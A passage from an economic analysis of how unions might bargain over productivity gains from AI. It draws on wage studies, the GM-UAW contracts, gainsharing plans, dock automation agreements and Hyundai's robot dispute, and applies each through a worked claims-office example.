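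An employer may also refuse to share information by claiming it is confidential. In *Detroit Edison v. NLRB* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that a company did not have to give a union its confidential aptitude tests, and an employer could make a similar argument about a supplier's software. An employer with a genuine need for secrecy is normally expected to discuss a compromise, such as letting an outside accountant see the documents. The union seldom needs the software itself, because it can get most of what it needs from monthly claims by type, hours, reopened claims, time spent checking the AI, and the AI bills. It should ask for these records before the employer replaces the old system, because the baseline data may disappear with it.

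German law gives workers more technical help. Works councils, which are legally separate from unions, have a right to timely information about planned uses of AI. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess the introduction or use of AI no longer has to prove that it needs an outside expert. The employer pays for the expert, though the two must still agree on who it is and what the work will cost. In companies with more than 100 permanent employees, an economic committee also receives information about the company's finances and its plans to rationalise work, unless disclosure would endanger business secrets.

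A German works council has a right to an expert but generally cannot negotiate pay that a collective agreement normally sets. It can use the expert's findings to press for training or limits on monitoring, and union negotiators can use them too if the council is free to share them. An American union can bargain over both pay and the technology's effects, but usually has to hire its own expert.

### Who gets the gain when nobody bargains over it

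The Danish study is the most careful test of whether workers who use AI earn more. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey answers to official monthly records of pay and hours, and compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupations before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Up to December 2024, chatbots made no detectable difference to pay, and the study rules out an average effect larger than 2%. Even daily users and people who reported saving more than an hour a day showed no gain. Users whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots earned about 9% more than similar non-users, and other users about 4% more, but those gaps existed before ChatGPT.

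A widely quoted estimate that workers receive only 3% to 7% of the gains comes from an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked workers how much time chatbots saved them and how much chatbots had changed their earnings. People who reported saving 10% more of their time reported only 0.3% to 0.7% more pay, with the higher figure where employers encouraged use. At the claims office, where productivity rose by 17%, that rate would mean a raise of roughly $300 to $700. Humlum and Vestergaard warned that the official pay records were too imprecise to confirm the rate, and the main text of the 2026 version no longer includes it.

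The official records give a looser bound. Users reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. If employers had passed all of that on, pay would have risen by about 3%. The 2026 version excludes a rise that large, but a rise of 1.5% is within its margin of error, so the study is consistent with workers receiving none of the gain or half of it. The tools were the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less than current AI.

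It is unclear whether employers kept the gains that workers did not receive. About 85% of users who saved time spent some of it on other tasks, and the researchers had no company accounts after 2022, so they could not tell whether profits rose. Collective agreements cover 81% of Danish workers, although many also negotiate part of their pay individually. Pay results for teachers, whose agreements are centralised, did not differ systematically from those for software developers, who mostly negotiate at their own firms. But the gains were so small that there was little to divide under any bargaining system.

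Chatbot users who changed occupation saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. AI probably explains only part of the difference, because most of the comparison group stayed in the same occupation and people often change occupation for higher pay anyway. If AI does open better jobs to claims handlers, it also raises what they could earn elsewhere, and with it their pay in their current jobs.

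The European firms look more generous. Aldasoro and colleagues found that pay per employee was 3.3% higher at firms that had adopted AI, while employment was no different. Value added per employee rose by almost the same percentage, so the labour share would have hardly changed. The same rule at the claims office would take pay to about $70,000, which may make the result attractive for unions to quote, but the pay difference may not come from AI. Older research on rent sharing would predict a raise of at most 0.5% from a productivity gain that small, and adopters may simply employ better-paid people. The survey's definition of AI also includes big data analytics, and its data start three years before ChatGPT, so much of what it measures is older technology.

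*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, presents evidence that AI is holding down American pay. It uses records of what people do with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and classes an occupation as highly exposed if at least half of its tasks appear in those records. From 2023 to 2025, real pay in highly exposed occupations was about 6.7% lower, relative to other occupations, than the earlier gap between them would suggest. Employment did not change significantly. A Fortune article, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), presented this as a sign that productivity gains were going to employers. That is one possible explanation, but the paper has no data on productivity or profit.

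The pay figures are fragile. Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed. With a threshold of 40% of tasks instead of 50%, the effect shrinks to 1.9%, and with 60% it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. The effect is largest at the middle threshold, although Edlich and Slok interpret the results as a gradient in which more exposed jobs suffer more. In their appendix, real pay fell 6.1% for computer programmers and rose 2.6% for customer service representatives, who are probably the closest of the 11 to claims handlers. Edlich and Slok also acknowledge that the aftermath of the pandemic may have distorted pay after 2023.

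Two other studies of American occupations found that pay rose instead. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) used household survey data up to August 2025 and concluded that short-run productivity gains had led to higher wages. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that real hourly earnings rose by about 2% over three years in occupations whose exposure to AI had increased more, but attributed this to changes in who held the jobs rather than to higher pay for the same workers.

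A change in hiring can produce that pattern. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) examined payroll records for millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no sign of widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed jobs, mainly because employers had hired fewer of them. Suppose 100 of the claims office's staff are trainees on $42,000 and the other 900 average $62,000. If the office stops replacing trainees, average pay eventually rises from $60,000 to $62,000, or 3.3%, without anyone getting a raise. The people the office never hired lose out, and they have no vote in the union.

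In the Danish data, young people's employment also fell in several occupations exposed to AI, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Employers may have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, or for unrelated reasons.

| Study | Who is compared | Latest data | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users and non-users in the same occupation | December 2024 | None detected; above 2% ruled out |
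| Aldasoro and colleagues | European firms that resemble US adopters and firms that do not | 2024 | 3.3% higher |
| Edlich and Slok | 11 US occupations with heavy AI use and 310 others | 2025 | 6.7% lower |
| *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* | US occupations whose exposure rose more and less | Three-year changes | About 2% higher, from a changing workforce |

These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies compare different groups. If AI lowered the pay of every claims handler in a country equally, comparing AI users with non-users would show no effect, while comparing claims handlers with other occupations would show the fall. If AI-using firms hired more senior staff, average pay would rise at those firms even if no individual earned more. None of the studies tracks pay, profit and prices at the same firms, so none can show how a particular gain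 was divided.

The union should ask the claims office for records of what staff employed throughout the period earned each year, and compare their pay with the office's value added and the fees insurers paid. If these employees' pay rose by 2% while value added rose by 17%, the union would have a stronger case than any national average could give it.

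## Tying wages to productivity by formula

Once the union and the claims office trust the same figures, they can write a rule into the contract that bases pay on those figures without new negotiations. The rule can guarantee a yearly raise in advance, at the rate the two sides expect productivity to grow, or adjust pay afterwards based on the results. American carmakers guaranteed raises in advance for more than 30 years.

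### The General Motors contracts

In 1948 General Motors (GM) and the United Auto Workers (UAW) signed a two-year contract for 225,000 workers. Its cost-of-living clause, the first at a major American company, adjusted pay every three months in line with consumer prices. Workers got an immediate raise of 11 cents an hour, and GM could take back at most five cents of it if prices fell. A second clause, the annual improvement factor, added a few cents an hour each year so that workers' buying power would grow.

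GM and the UAW renewed the deal for five years in May 1950, with an improvement factor of four cents, or about 2% of average pay in the industry. The UAW president's *Report to the Membership* (Reuther, 1951) reproduces the clause, which attributes rising living standards to technological progress, better tools and a cooperative attitude on all sides, and endorses the aim "to produce more with the same amount of human effort". GM therefore owed the four cents whether its own productivity had risen by 1% or 5% that year, and nobody had to work out how much of the rise came from new machines. A union that won the same terms today would avoid having to argue over how much of a productivity gain came from AI.

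Reuther valued the whole package at 35 cents an hour, or $700 a year, by the fifth year. He said the union wanted both clauses because wages had risen by more than 50 cents an hour between 1940 and 1950, but higher prices had left workers with only six cents more in buying power. According to Widick (1950), another UAW leader, Emil Mazey, told members that the cost-of-living clause would protect them if prices soared, and that they would still get four cents a year if a depression came. Many of the nearly 200 delegates who met to ratify the contract were uneasy about its five-year term, and about the leaders announcing it before delegates could study it.

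GM expected the contract to cost it $1bn, including pensions and company-paid health care. In return it got predictable labour costs, according to MotorCities, a Detroit heritage organisation. Both sides had just seen a 104-day strike at Chrysler put 100,000 people out of work. The union's main concession was to give up the voice it had sought in production and investment decisions and confine its demands to pay and benefits in the 1948 and 1950 contracts, according to the encyclopedia article *General Motors-United Auto Workers Landmark Contracts*. A claims union that accepted the same bargain would share the gains from AI but have little say in how the office used it.

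The contract's long term soon caused trouble. By about 1952 the cost-of-living clause had added 26 cents an hour to wages, and the union wanted GM to make 21 cents of that permanent and raise the improvement factor to five cents. TIME's *Wages & Salaries* noted that GM did not have to reopen the contract until 1955. The company still agreed to the five cents in 1953. A factor fixed in cents also becomes a smaller percentage of wages as they rise. The Detroit Free Press reported that in 1955 the two sides changed the factor to six cents or 2.5%, whichever was higher. It later became 3% a year.

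### How the pattern spread and ended

Ford adopted the clauses in 1950. Chrysler followed in December, voluntarily changing its existing contract and extending it to August 1955, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1951). By Reuther's count, more than a million workers had such contracts by January 1951. The formula did not end strikes, however. In 1970 GM's workers struck for two months over wages, pensions and the cost-of-living formula itself, according to the magazine America.

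The 3% factor was close to the industry's long-run productivity growth but well above its growth in bad years. *Collective Bargaining and Disinflation*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland article by Sniderman and Littman, puts productivity growth among vehicle makers at 3.2% a year from 1957 to 1982, but only 1.0% a year from 1977 to 1982. Over those last five years, labour cost per unit of output rose by 13.9% a year and car prices by 7.0%. The carmakers could not raise prices as fast as labour costs because customers could buy Japanese cars instead.

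Chrysler broke the pattern first. In 1979, when it was close to failure, the union let it pay the 3% raise 26 weeks late in the first year, 18 weeks late in the second and nine weeks late in the third. Labor Notes' *Labor History* puts the cost to a full-time worker at $524. *Collective bargaining in 1982* (Ruben, 1983) reports that Ford and GM dropped the factor in 1982 but kept the cost-of-living clause, and that workers received job protections and a profit-sharing plan. GM had accepted a union proposal to pass any savings on to car buyers through lower prices, but the first round of talks then collapsed, partly over how it would do so.

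Chrysler restored the 3% in 1983, and Sniderman and Littman thought Ford's and GM's workers would ask for the same. But Katz (1987) notes that the UAW's national contracts after 1980 gave smaller raises than the old formula would have, and links this to foreign competition. The formula had worked while the three companies followed the same wage rule and had few outside rivals, and a single claims office could not count on either condition.

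### Gainsharing plans

Gainsharing leaves basic pay unchanged and adds a bonus paid out of measured savings in labour or production costs, whatever the firm's profit. *Productivity Sharing Programs* (1981), a study by the US government's audit office (GAO), explains the best-known plans with worked examples.

Joseph Scanlon devised his plan in the 1930s to rescue a failing company. Its baseline is payroll as a percentage of the value of production, meaning sales adjusted for changes in inventory. Suppose payroll has normally been 20%. In a month with $1m of production the plan allows $200,000 for payroll, and if the firm spends only $160,000, the other $40,000 goes into a bonus pool. Workers usually get 75% of the pool and the firm 25%, though many firms first hold some of it back to cover months when payroll exceeds the baseline. Committees of workers and managers meet monthly to consider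 ideas for saving money.

Allen Rucker's plan, which also dates from the Depression, uses value added instead of sales. A firm that sells $900,000 of goods, adds $100,000 to its stock and uses $500,000 of materials has value added of $500,000. If payroll is normally $300,000, the baseline is 60%. If payroll falls to $270,000 while value added stays the same, the $30,000 saved goes into a pool, and workers receive the same 60% of it, or $18,000. They also gain by wasting less material, because that raises value added. The plan needs a steady relationship between payroll and value added, and consultants do not install it if five to seven years of records show otherwise.

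Improshare, which the engineer Mitchell Fein introduced in the 1970s, measures productivity in hours instead of dollars. In GAO's example, a factory's past records imply that a month's output should take 2,880 hours, including the time of support staff. The workers do it in 2,280. The firm pays them for half of the 600 hours they saved, which raises their pay by about 13%. If they take longer than the baseline, they get no bonus but keep their basic pay. The firm does not need to show them its accounts.

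Bonuses at the claims office would differ a good deal between plans. The table uses the office's earlier figures, but with 1,050,000 claims a year instead of 900,000. The last column also includes a $4m cut in the fees that insurers pay. The table assumes that the office holds nothing back as a reserve.

| Plan | Baseline | Saving with AI | Workers' split | Bonus per worker | Bonus after the fee cut |
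|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | Payroll is 66.7% of revenue | $10m | 75% | $7,500 | $5,500 |
| Rucker | Payroll is 85.7% of value added | $10.3m | 85.7% | $8,800 | $5,900 |
| Improshare | Two hours per claim | 300,000 hours | 50% | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The Scanlon formula starts from revenue, so it leaves out the $3m AI bill. The Rucker formula deducts the bill first but still pays more, because labour's share of value added is so large at this office. An Improshare bonus does not change when fees fall, so the office absorbs the whole cut.

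### How the plans have performed

GAO interviewed 36 firms with such plans. The 24 that supplied figures reported savings of about 17% of the cost of the workers involved. Savings averaged almost 23% for plans more than five years old and 8.5% for newer ones, though this may be partly because firms abandon plans that disappoint. Only four firms could document where their savings came from.

Kaufman (1992) surveyed every known user of Improshare and received 112 responses. The median firm's productivity was about 8% higher after one year and 17.5% higher by the third, when the gains began to level off. A sizeable part of the gain came from fewer defects and less downtime. The survey had no comparison group of similar firms, so it cannot show how much of the improvement would have happened anyway. Larger firms gained less, so a shared bonus may work less well in an office of 1,000 people, where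 one person's effort barely changes it.

A bonus may also replace raises that workers would otherwise have had. Kaufman (1998), in *The Effects of Gain Sharing on the Basic Wage*, compared firms' hourly pay with that of their industries before and after they adopted Improshare. Bonuses averaged 6.7% of pay in the first year. Each 1% of pay received as a first-year bonus was associated with basic pay about 0.5% lower two years later than it would otherwise have been, though the result was not robust. The effect seemed weaker in unionised firms, but those samples were very small. If the same pattern held at the claims office, lower basic pay would offset roughly half of a $5,000 bonus within two years unless the union also negotiated normal raises.

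Many plans do not last. In Kaufman's sample, 23.2% of firms had dropped Improshare by 1988. One manufacturer in GAO's study dropped its plan after six months even though bonuses had averaged 9%. It had laid off some staff soon after the plan began, for reasons elsewhere in the company, and the remaining workers feared they would lose their jobs if they became more productive. Claims handlers asked to help improve an AI system would have more reason to fear this.

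Union involvement seems to help. Kim and Voos (1997), in *Unionization, Union Involvement, and the Performance of Gainsharing Programs*, studied 217 workplaces in the United States and Canada. Gainsharing plans did better in union workplaces than in non-union ones if the union helped to run them, and worse if it did not. Managers rated the plans' success themselves, but they have no obvious reason to flatter the union. Kim (1999), in *Determinants of the Survival of Gainsharing Programs*, found that plans were also more likely to survive where employees had voted for them, where few people shared each bonus and where the company was financially healthy. The claims office could keep the groups small by giving each department its own bonus, provided that departments did not compete for the easy claims.

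### Two rules at the claims office

The union could instead put the gain into basic pay. Under an in-step rule, pay rises by the same percentage as value added per worker, which takes it to $70,300 and gives workers $10.3m of the $12m gain. Under a rule copied from the carmakers, pay rises by 3% a year and reaches about $69,600 after five years, regardless of how much the AI raises productivity. Final pay is similar, but the in-step rule raises it much earlier. If the whole gain arrives in the first year, each worker receives about $51,400 extra over five years under the in-step rule, compared with $28,100 under the 3% rule.

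They diverge when the forecast is wrong. The table assumes 1,000 staff and steady prices, and shows the fifth year.

| Value added in year five | Pay, in step | Profit | Pay, 3% a year | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70m (the AI adds nothing) | $60,000 | $10m | $69,600 | $0.4m |
| $78m (insurers win lower fees) | $66,900 | $11.1m | $69,600 | $8.4m |
| $82m (as forecast) | $70,300 | $11.7m | $69,600 | $12.4m |
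| $100m (the AI keeps improving) | $85,700 | $14.3m | $69,600 | $30.4m |

The fixed raise protects workers if the AI does worse than expected, but it could wipe out the office's profit. If the AI does better than expected, the owners get nearly all the gains. A union that expects rapid progress should therefore prefer the in-step rule, though it may not have the power to win it. Pay of $70,300 would give workers 63% of the surplus in the Nash formula, compared with the 50% that led to $66,000. A compromise would raise pay by half the percentage increase in value added, to $65,100, at a cost to the office of $5.1m.

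### Where the formulas fail

AI can make a baseline out of date within months. Suppose output per hour at the claims office rises by 17% in the first year and 10% in each of the next two. If the baseline stayed the same, the yearly Improshare bonus would be $5,000, then $8,500, then $12,350. The employer would argue, with some justification, that the staff's skills had not improved that much. If it reset the baseline every year, staff would be paid only once for each improvement, and the bonus would be $5,000 in the first year and $3,000 in each of the next two.

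Resetting the baseline also discourages workers from raising productivity, since a good year raises the next year's target. GAO traces this worry to Frederick Halsey, who saw before 1900 that workers on piece rates held back because they expected managers to raise the standard. Before resetting the baseline, the office could add each year's bonus to basic pay so that workers keep what they have already earned.

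Employers object that gains from new equipment belong to whoever paid for it. Under Improshare, a firm that changes its technology significantly or spends more than $15,000 on equipment may revise the baseline to keep 90% of the labour saved, as Kaufman explains. If the claims office credited the whole improvement to AI, the bonus would fall from $5,000 to $1,000. A union with a standard Improshare contract could lose most of the AI gain this way, so it should settle in advance whether AI counts as new equipment.

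The employer's objection is stronger when the system requires a lot of spending. If the office must also spend $7m a year on records and software, as in the earlier example, the in-step rule leaves it only $1.7m of the gain to cover that cost, so it would not buy the system. Applying the rule after deducting the $7m would raise pay to $64,300 and leave the owners $0.7m better off, though they might well want more than that to take the risk.

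Falling demand creates the opposite problem. If a recession cut value added from $82m to $65.6m, the in-step rule would reduce pay to $56,200. Members would probably insist on a floor at the old $60,000, so the owners would bear part of the loss. With the fixed 3%, payroll in the fifth year would exceed value added by $4m, and the office would almost certainly cut jobs, since the contract would set wages but not the number of jobs. Gainsharing costs the firm less in a slump because it does not raise basic pay. One metal manufacturer in GAO's study saved $64,500 in five months and lost $96,000 against its baseline in the other seven, but kept the plan because it expected business to recover.

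### Whether to defend the labour share

The in-step rule keeps the labour share at 86%. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, argue that a falling share can be good for workers. Average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per hour, or

w = λ(Y/L)

where λ is the labour share, Y is output and L is hours worked. Automation lowers λ but raises Y/L, so pay can move either way. Autor and Kausik prove that in a competitive economy, where doubling both labour and capital doubles output, the labour share that gives the highest pay depends only on capital per hour of work. If the actual share is above that level, automation that lowers it will raise pay.

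A simplified version of their model shows why. Output per hour is roughly A × k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour and A is the general level of technology. If A is 1, k is 200, and λ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, output per hour rises from 8.3 to 14.1. Pay rises from 5.0 to 7.1, even though workers receive a smaller share of output.

Autor and Kausik estimate that the labour share is higher than the level that would maximise pay in all 12 rich countries they studied. In the United States, they estimate that a 1% fall in the share would raise average pay by about 2.4%. They attribute about 16% of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling share.

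The estimates depend on a questionable choice of units. If the same capital is measured in thousands of dollars, so that k is 0.2 instead of 200, the same fall in λ lowers pay in the simplified model from 0.32 to 0.22. The formula for the 12 countries also includes the logarithm of k, so the size of the estimated effect, and perhaps its direction, depends partly on the units of capital. The American data end in 2019, before generative AI.

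Even if the estimates are right, they describe average pay across a whole economy, which can rise while claims handlers' pay falls. Autor and Kausik accept this, and add that a lower labour share widens inequality because few people own much capital. They also say that if firms' market power, rather than technology, were pushing the share down, their result would not hold and pay would fall. Bargaining over a surplus at one firm is closer to that case than to a competitive economy. Once the claims office has its AI and earns $82m, each percentage point of labour share is worth $820 per worker. A fall in the share from 86% to 73% would cost each worker $10,300, with nothing in return.

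The paper's argument is more useful before the office has bought anything. If the owners would invest only on terms that kept pay at or below $66,000, a union that held out for 86% would lose the investment, and its members would stay on $60,000, which is 86% of $70,000. Accepting 80% of $82,000 would raise each worker's pay by $6,000, to $66,000. The union should therefore judge a proposed formula by the pay it is likely to produce, and use the labour share mainly to check how much of the gain the owners are keeping.

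## Trading consent to new technology for money, job security or shorter hours

A wage formula pays workers after AI has raised productivity. If a contract limits how the employer may use AI, the union can also negotiate a buyout, giving up rules that slow new technology, or a veto over it, in exchange for money, job guarantees or shorter hours. At the claims office, the union could trade away the rule that a second handler must check every large claim.

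### The 1960 agreement on the Pacific docks

Dockers on the US Pacific coast agreed to the best-known buyout in October 1960. Over the years their union, the ILWU, had won rules that kept crews large and loads small, and the employers wanted to bring in machinery. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), which this employers' group signed with the union, loosened the rules in three main ways:

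- The old limits on the size of a sling load survived only where crews still worked as they had when the union negotiated them. Elsewhere the employer chose the load, within safe limits.
- Dockers could no longer insist on handling the same cargo several times. Goods that arrived on pallets could go to the ship without anyone repacking them.
- A crew could shrink to about nine people when machines moved the cargo, and employers no longer had to hire anyone the work did not need.

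When employers introduced a new method, they had to discuss crew sizes with the union. If the talks failed, employers could set the sizes themselves while the dispute went through the grievance procedure. The union kept a ban on "speed-up", which the agreement defined as an onerous workload on the individual. The definition excluded higher output from better machines.

In return the employers agreed to put $29m into a fund, made up of $1.5m they had already set aside and $5m a year for five and a half years. The two sides fixed the sum in advance instead of tying it to savings or tonnage, so nobody had to measure what the machines contributed. The fixed sum also capped the employers' cost, because benefits would shrink if the money ran short. If dockers stopped work in breach of the agreement, the employers could cut their payments by up to $13,650 a day, about a day's share of the annual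 $5m.

Part of the fund guaranteed dockers a minimum number of paid hours a week, but only if the new working methods, rather than a fall in trade, had reduced their hours. The rest paid for other benefits, including early retirement.

The agreement let the industry ship cargo in truck-sized containers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Port Labor Deal Struck*. Containers let each docker move far more cargo an hour, so the ports could handle far more trade with fewer people. Air Freight News (2023) credits the deal with helping West Coast ports benefit from growing trade with Asia in the 1960s, while resistance to automation held back East Coast ports. But the West Coast ports are also closer to Asia, so they would probably have gained much of this trade anyway.

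Dockers who kept their jobs are very well paid. Full-time registered workers on the West Coast earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Contract Highlights*. Several later contracts contributed to that figure, including one that let employers automate whole terminals from 2008 in return for better benefits. The association's *PMA-ILWU Contract* cites a study in which paid hours grew more than twice as much at automated terminals as at others between 2015 and 2021. But the automated terminals may have taken cargo from the others, so the study does not show that automation created work along the whole coast.

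The 1960 agreement committed the employers to payments only until mid-1966, and the union had to negotiate a second agreement to extend them to 1971. A claims union might not win a second agreement. If the office paid its staff half of the AI gain for five and a half years and then stopped, they would receive only 27.5% of the gain over ten years.

### Productivity bargaining in Britain

In July 1960 Esso agreed a similar exchange with the Transport and General Workers' Union and seven craft unions at its Fawley oil refinery, near Southampton. Pay rose by as much as 40%. *The employers' offensive* (Cliff, 1970), a Marxist critique, describes the agreement as the first major productivity deal in Britain. In productivity bargaining, as the British called this method, unions gave up long-standing working practices in return for higher pay. At Mobil's Coryton refinery, for example, they relaxed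 the boundaries between different crafts and between craft and production work, according to *Productivity, craftwork and flexibility* (Ritson, 2019).

The Fawley deal took about five years from start to finish. Esso began looking for inefficiencies in mid-1957, spent most of 1959 discussing changes with staff, signed in July 1960 and took another two years to carry out the terms. When Britain's Prices and Incomes Board, a government body, studied 40 productivity agreements, the trade magazine Commercial Motor concluded that quick deals were practically impossible.

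Government pay policy encouraged quick deals all the same. In March 1965, a minister confirmed that the government would make sure its incomes policy did not harm agreements like Fawley's (Hansard, 1965). Employers that wanted to pay more than the policy allowed therefore had a reason to call an ordinary raise a productivity deal. *Whatever Happened to Productivity Bargaining?* contrasts two views of productivity agreements. A royal commission thought in 1968 that genuine ones could solve many problems at work, while a later critic argued that productivity agreements had destroyed the pay policy and wanted any general revival "resisted like the plague".

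Cliff objected from the workers' side that the headline increase overstated what the unions had received for their concessions, because many workers elsewhere won raises in the same years without giving anything up. A claims union could make the same mistake. The TELUS call-centre staff won 12.25% over nearly five years without giving up any rules. If the claims office offered 15% over the same period for dropping the second check, only about three percentage points would be payment for giving up the rule.

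### Limits on automation on the East Coast docks

Dockers on the US East and Gulf coasts used their leverage mainly to keep limits on technology. In October 2024, 45,000 members of their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), struck for three days. They returned to work after winning a 62% raise over six years, which takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, according to Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025). The raise depended on the two sides agreeing on automation terms by 15 January 2025, which they did a week early.

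Members voted nearly 99% in favour, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). The two sides signed the contract on 11 March, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *USMX-ILA Master Contract Memorandum of Settlement*. The union's president, who was urging members to ratify the deal, put its cost to employers at $35bn, nearly twice that of the previous contract (FreightWaves, *ILA sends longshore contract to rank and file for approval*).

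The contract, which the employers' group USMX publishes, runs to September 2030. It bans terminals and equipment that work without any human involvement, as well as remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships. Employers may use remotely controlled cranes to stack containers in the yard, but need at least one operator for each crane while the cranes are serving ships and trucks at the same time. The contract also bars employers from using AI for clerical work.

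The employer must follow a set procedure before it buys any other new technology. It first notifies the union, and local negotiators then have 120 days to agree on crew sizes and job protections. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the matter before it goes to binding arbitration. If every step runs its full length, the process takes at least seven months, plus the hearing. A union official told members that new technology would need "mutual consent", but the arbitrator can approve it over the union's objection. The union also made a concession, since it had earlier refused even partial automation, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA members ratify 6 year contract with accommodations for technology*.

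The same procedure would delay the claims office's AI by about seven months. Each month of delay would cost the office up to $1m, so it would pay at most about $7m to skip the procedure. A ban on clerical AI would be much more powerful, because settling claims is clerical work. The office's value added would stay at $70m, leaving no gain to share unless the union later sold an exemption.

The ILA also negotiated a payment that has outlasted the Pacific fund. Since 1960 employers have paid a royalty of $1 a ton on container cargo that ILA members do not pack or unpack, and the money supplements dockers' wages. Total royalty payments grew with container traffic, whereas the Pacific fund was a fixed sum. But the rate is still $1 a ton, and inflation has removed about nine-tenths of its value.

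### Job security at Hyundai

Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, plans to use Atlas humanoid robots, made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, at a factory in Georgia in the United States from 2028 and later at other plants. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that the union demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions in response to AI, along with a share of profit. In June more than 86% of the union's roughly 40,000 members voted to strike.

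From July to 21 August they stopped work for 60 hours in total, including their first full-day strike in ten years. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026) puts the loss at about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won of sales, or roughly $1.7bn. Some buyers will have waited for their cars, so the lasting loss was probably smaller.

Hyundai Motor and its union reached a deal on 25 August. Members approved it on 31 August with 61.55% of votes cast, or just under half of all members, according to 최 (2026), in *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원*. Monthly basic pay rises by 100,000 won (about $72), and each worker receives a bonus of four months' pay plus 12.7m won. The retirement age will rise from 60 to 65 if the law changes.

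The union won much less on robots than it had asked for. Hyundai promised to share information about new projects, and both sides agreed that robotics and AI in factories were essential to the company's future. Hyundai will also hire 200 production workers in late 2027 and 300 in 2028. They will arrive during a large reshuffle of staff, as the company rebuilds part of its main Korean complex, according to 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*.

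*로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) describes the hiring promise as job security in exchange for a faster move to automated factories. This security is weak, because a promise to hire 500 people does not set a minimum number of jobs. If 2% of members left each year, 1,600 would leave in two years, more than three times the number of recruits.

Automation can also cut pay without cutting jobs, by removing overtime and night shifts. Hyundai and the union are therefore reviewing a fixed monthly salary for production workers, according to *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test* (Lee, 2026). The experts Lee quotes worry that a guaranteed income could lower productivity.

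### What a job guarantee costs

A common compromise is to rule out dismissals and let the workforce shrink by attrition, meaning that the employer does not replace people who leave. Suppose the number of claims is fixed and AI lets 850 people do the work of 1,000. If 5% of staff leave each year, the number left after t years is

1,000 × 0.95^t

This reaches 850 after about 3.2 years. Until then the office pays people it does not need. The table shows the number of surplus staff, assuming departures are spread evenly over each year.

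| Year | Staff at start | Staff at end | Average surplus staff | Cost at $60,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 950 | 125 | $7.5m |
| 2 | 950 | 903 | 76 | $4.6m |
| 3 | 903 | 857 | 30 | $1.8m |
| 4 (first two months) | 857 | 850 | 4 | under $0.1m |

The total is about $13.9m, after which the office saves the full $9m a year in wages. The real cost is somewhat lower, because surplus staff can do useful work, such as checking the AI, and the office avoids recruiting. If it had dismissed 150 people at the start, it would have needed about 135 recruits over the same period to replace normal leavers.

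Severance usually costs less than the guarantee. A year's pay for each of 150 dismissed workers costs $9m, while the guarantee costs as much as about 18 months' pay for each. The next table compares the options over five years, measuring the saving against the old payroll.

| Option | Staff after five years | Cost over five years | Saving left to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals without severance | 850 | none | $45m |
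| Dismissals with six months' pay | 850 | $4.5m | $40.5m |
| Dismissals with a year's pay | 850 | $9m | $36m |
| No dismissals, attrition only | 850 | $13.9m | $31.1m |
| 34-hour week on full pay | 1,000 | $45m | none |

Whether workers prefer severance or a guarantee should depend on the jobs available elsewhere. If dismissed handlers could move at once to their next-best option at $50,000, a year's severance would cover six years of lower pay. The guarantee would give the surplus staff about 231 extra years of employment in total, each worth $10,000 more than the alternative, so the office would spend $13.9m to make them $2.3m better off. But if AI has removed claims jobs everywhere and dismissed handlers cannot find work, each of those years is worth the full $60,000 to them. The office could also combine the two by promising no dismissals and offering a year's pay to anyone who leaves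 at once. If 150 people accepted, it would spend $9m instead of $13.9m.

The guarantee is riskier for the employer than it looks, because fewer people quit when other work is scarce. If attrition fell to 3% a year, the surplus would last more than five years and cost $23.4m. If better AI meant that 700 people could do the work from the start, the surplus would double. At the original attrition rate, the guarantee would then last seven years and cost about $59m, more than four times the original estimate. An employer that expects AI to improve quickly will want a limit on the promise, such as an end date or a maximum number of protected jobs.

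### Taking the gain as shorter hours

The Maritime Union of Australia wants the port operator DP World to shorten working hours in return for automation. Freight News' *Dockworkers demand 28-hour week over AI* reports that the union's members work 32 to 35 hours a week, depending on the terminal. The union is asking for 28 hours on full pay for everyone whose job is threatened by automation, and calls this a "social dividend" (Sexton, 2026, *AI demands a social dividend, wharfies say*). For someone on 35 hours, this would raise hourly pay by 25%.

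The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* reports the union's claim that automated trucks and other systems could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60% of DP World's dockers in Australia. If that is right, cutting the working week from 35 hours to 28 would save only about 170 of those jobs, because the remaining work would occupy about 670 people at 35 hours or 830 at 28. It would save fewer at terminals that already work 32 hours. If automation removed only a fifth of the work, the shorter week would save a much larger share of the threatened jobs.

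The union also points to a report it prepared with CICTAR, a pro-union research group, which found that wages had fallen from about half of DP World's Australian revenue to about a third since 2019. But revenue also has to cover what a firm buys from suppliers, and without those costs the report's figures cannot show how much of the decline went to profit.

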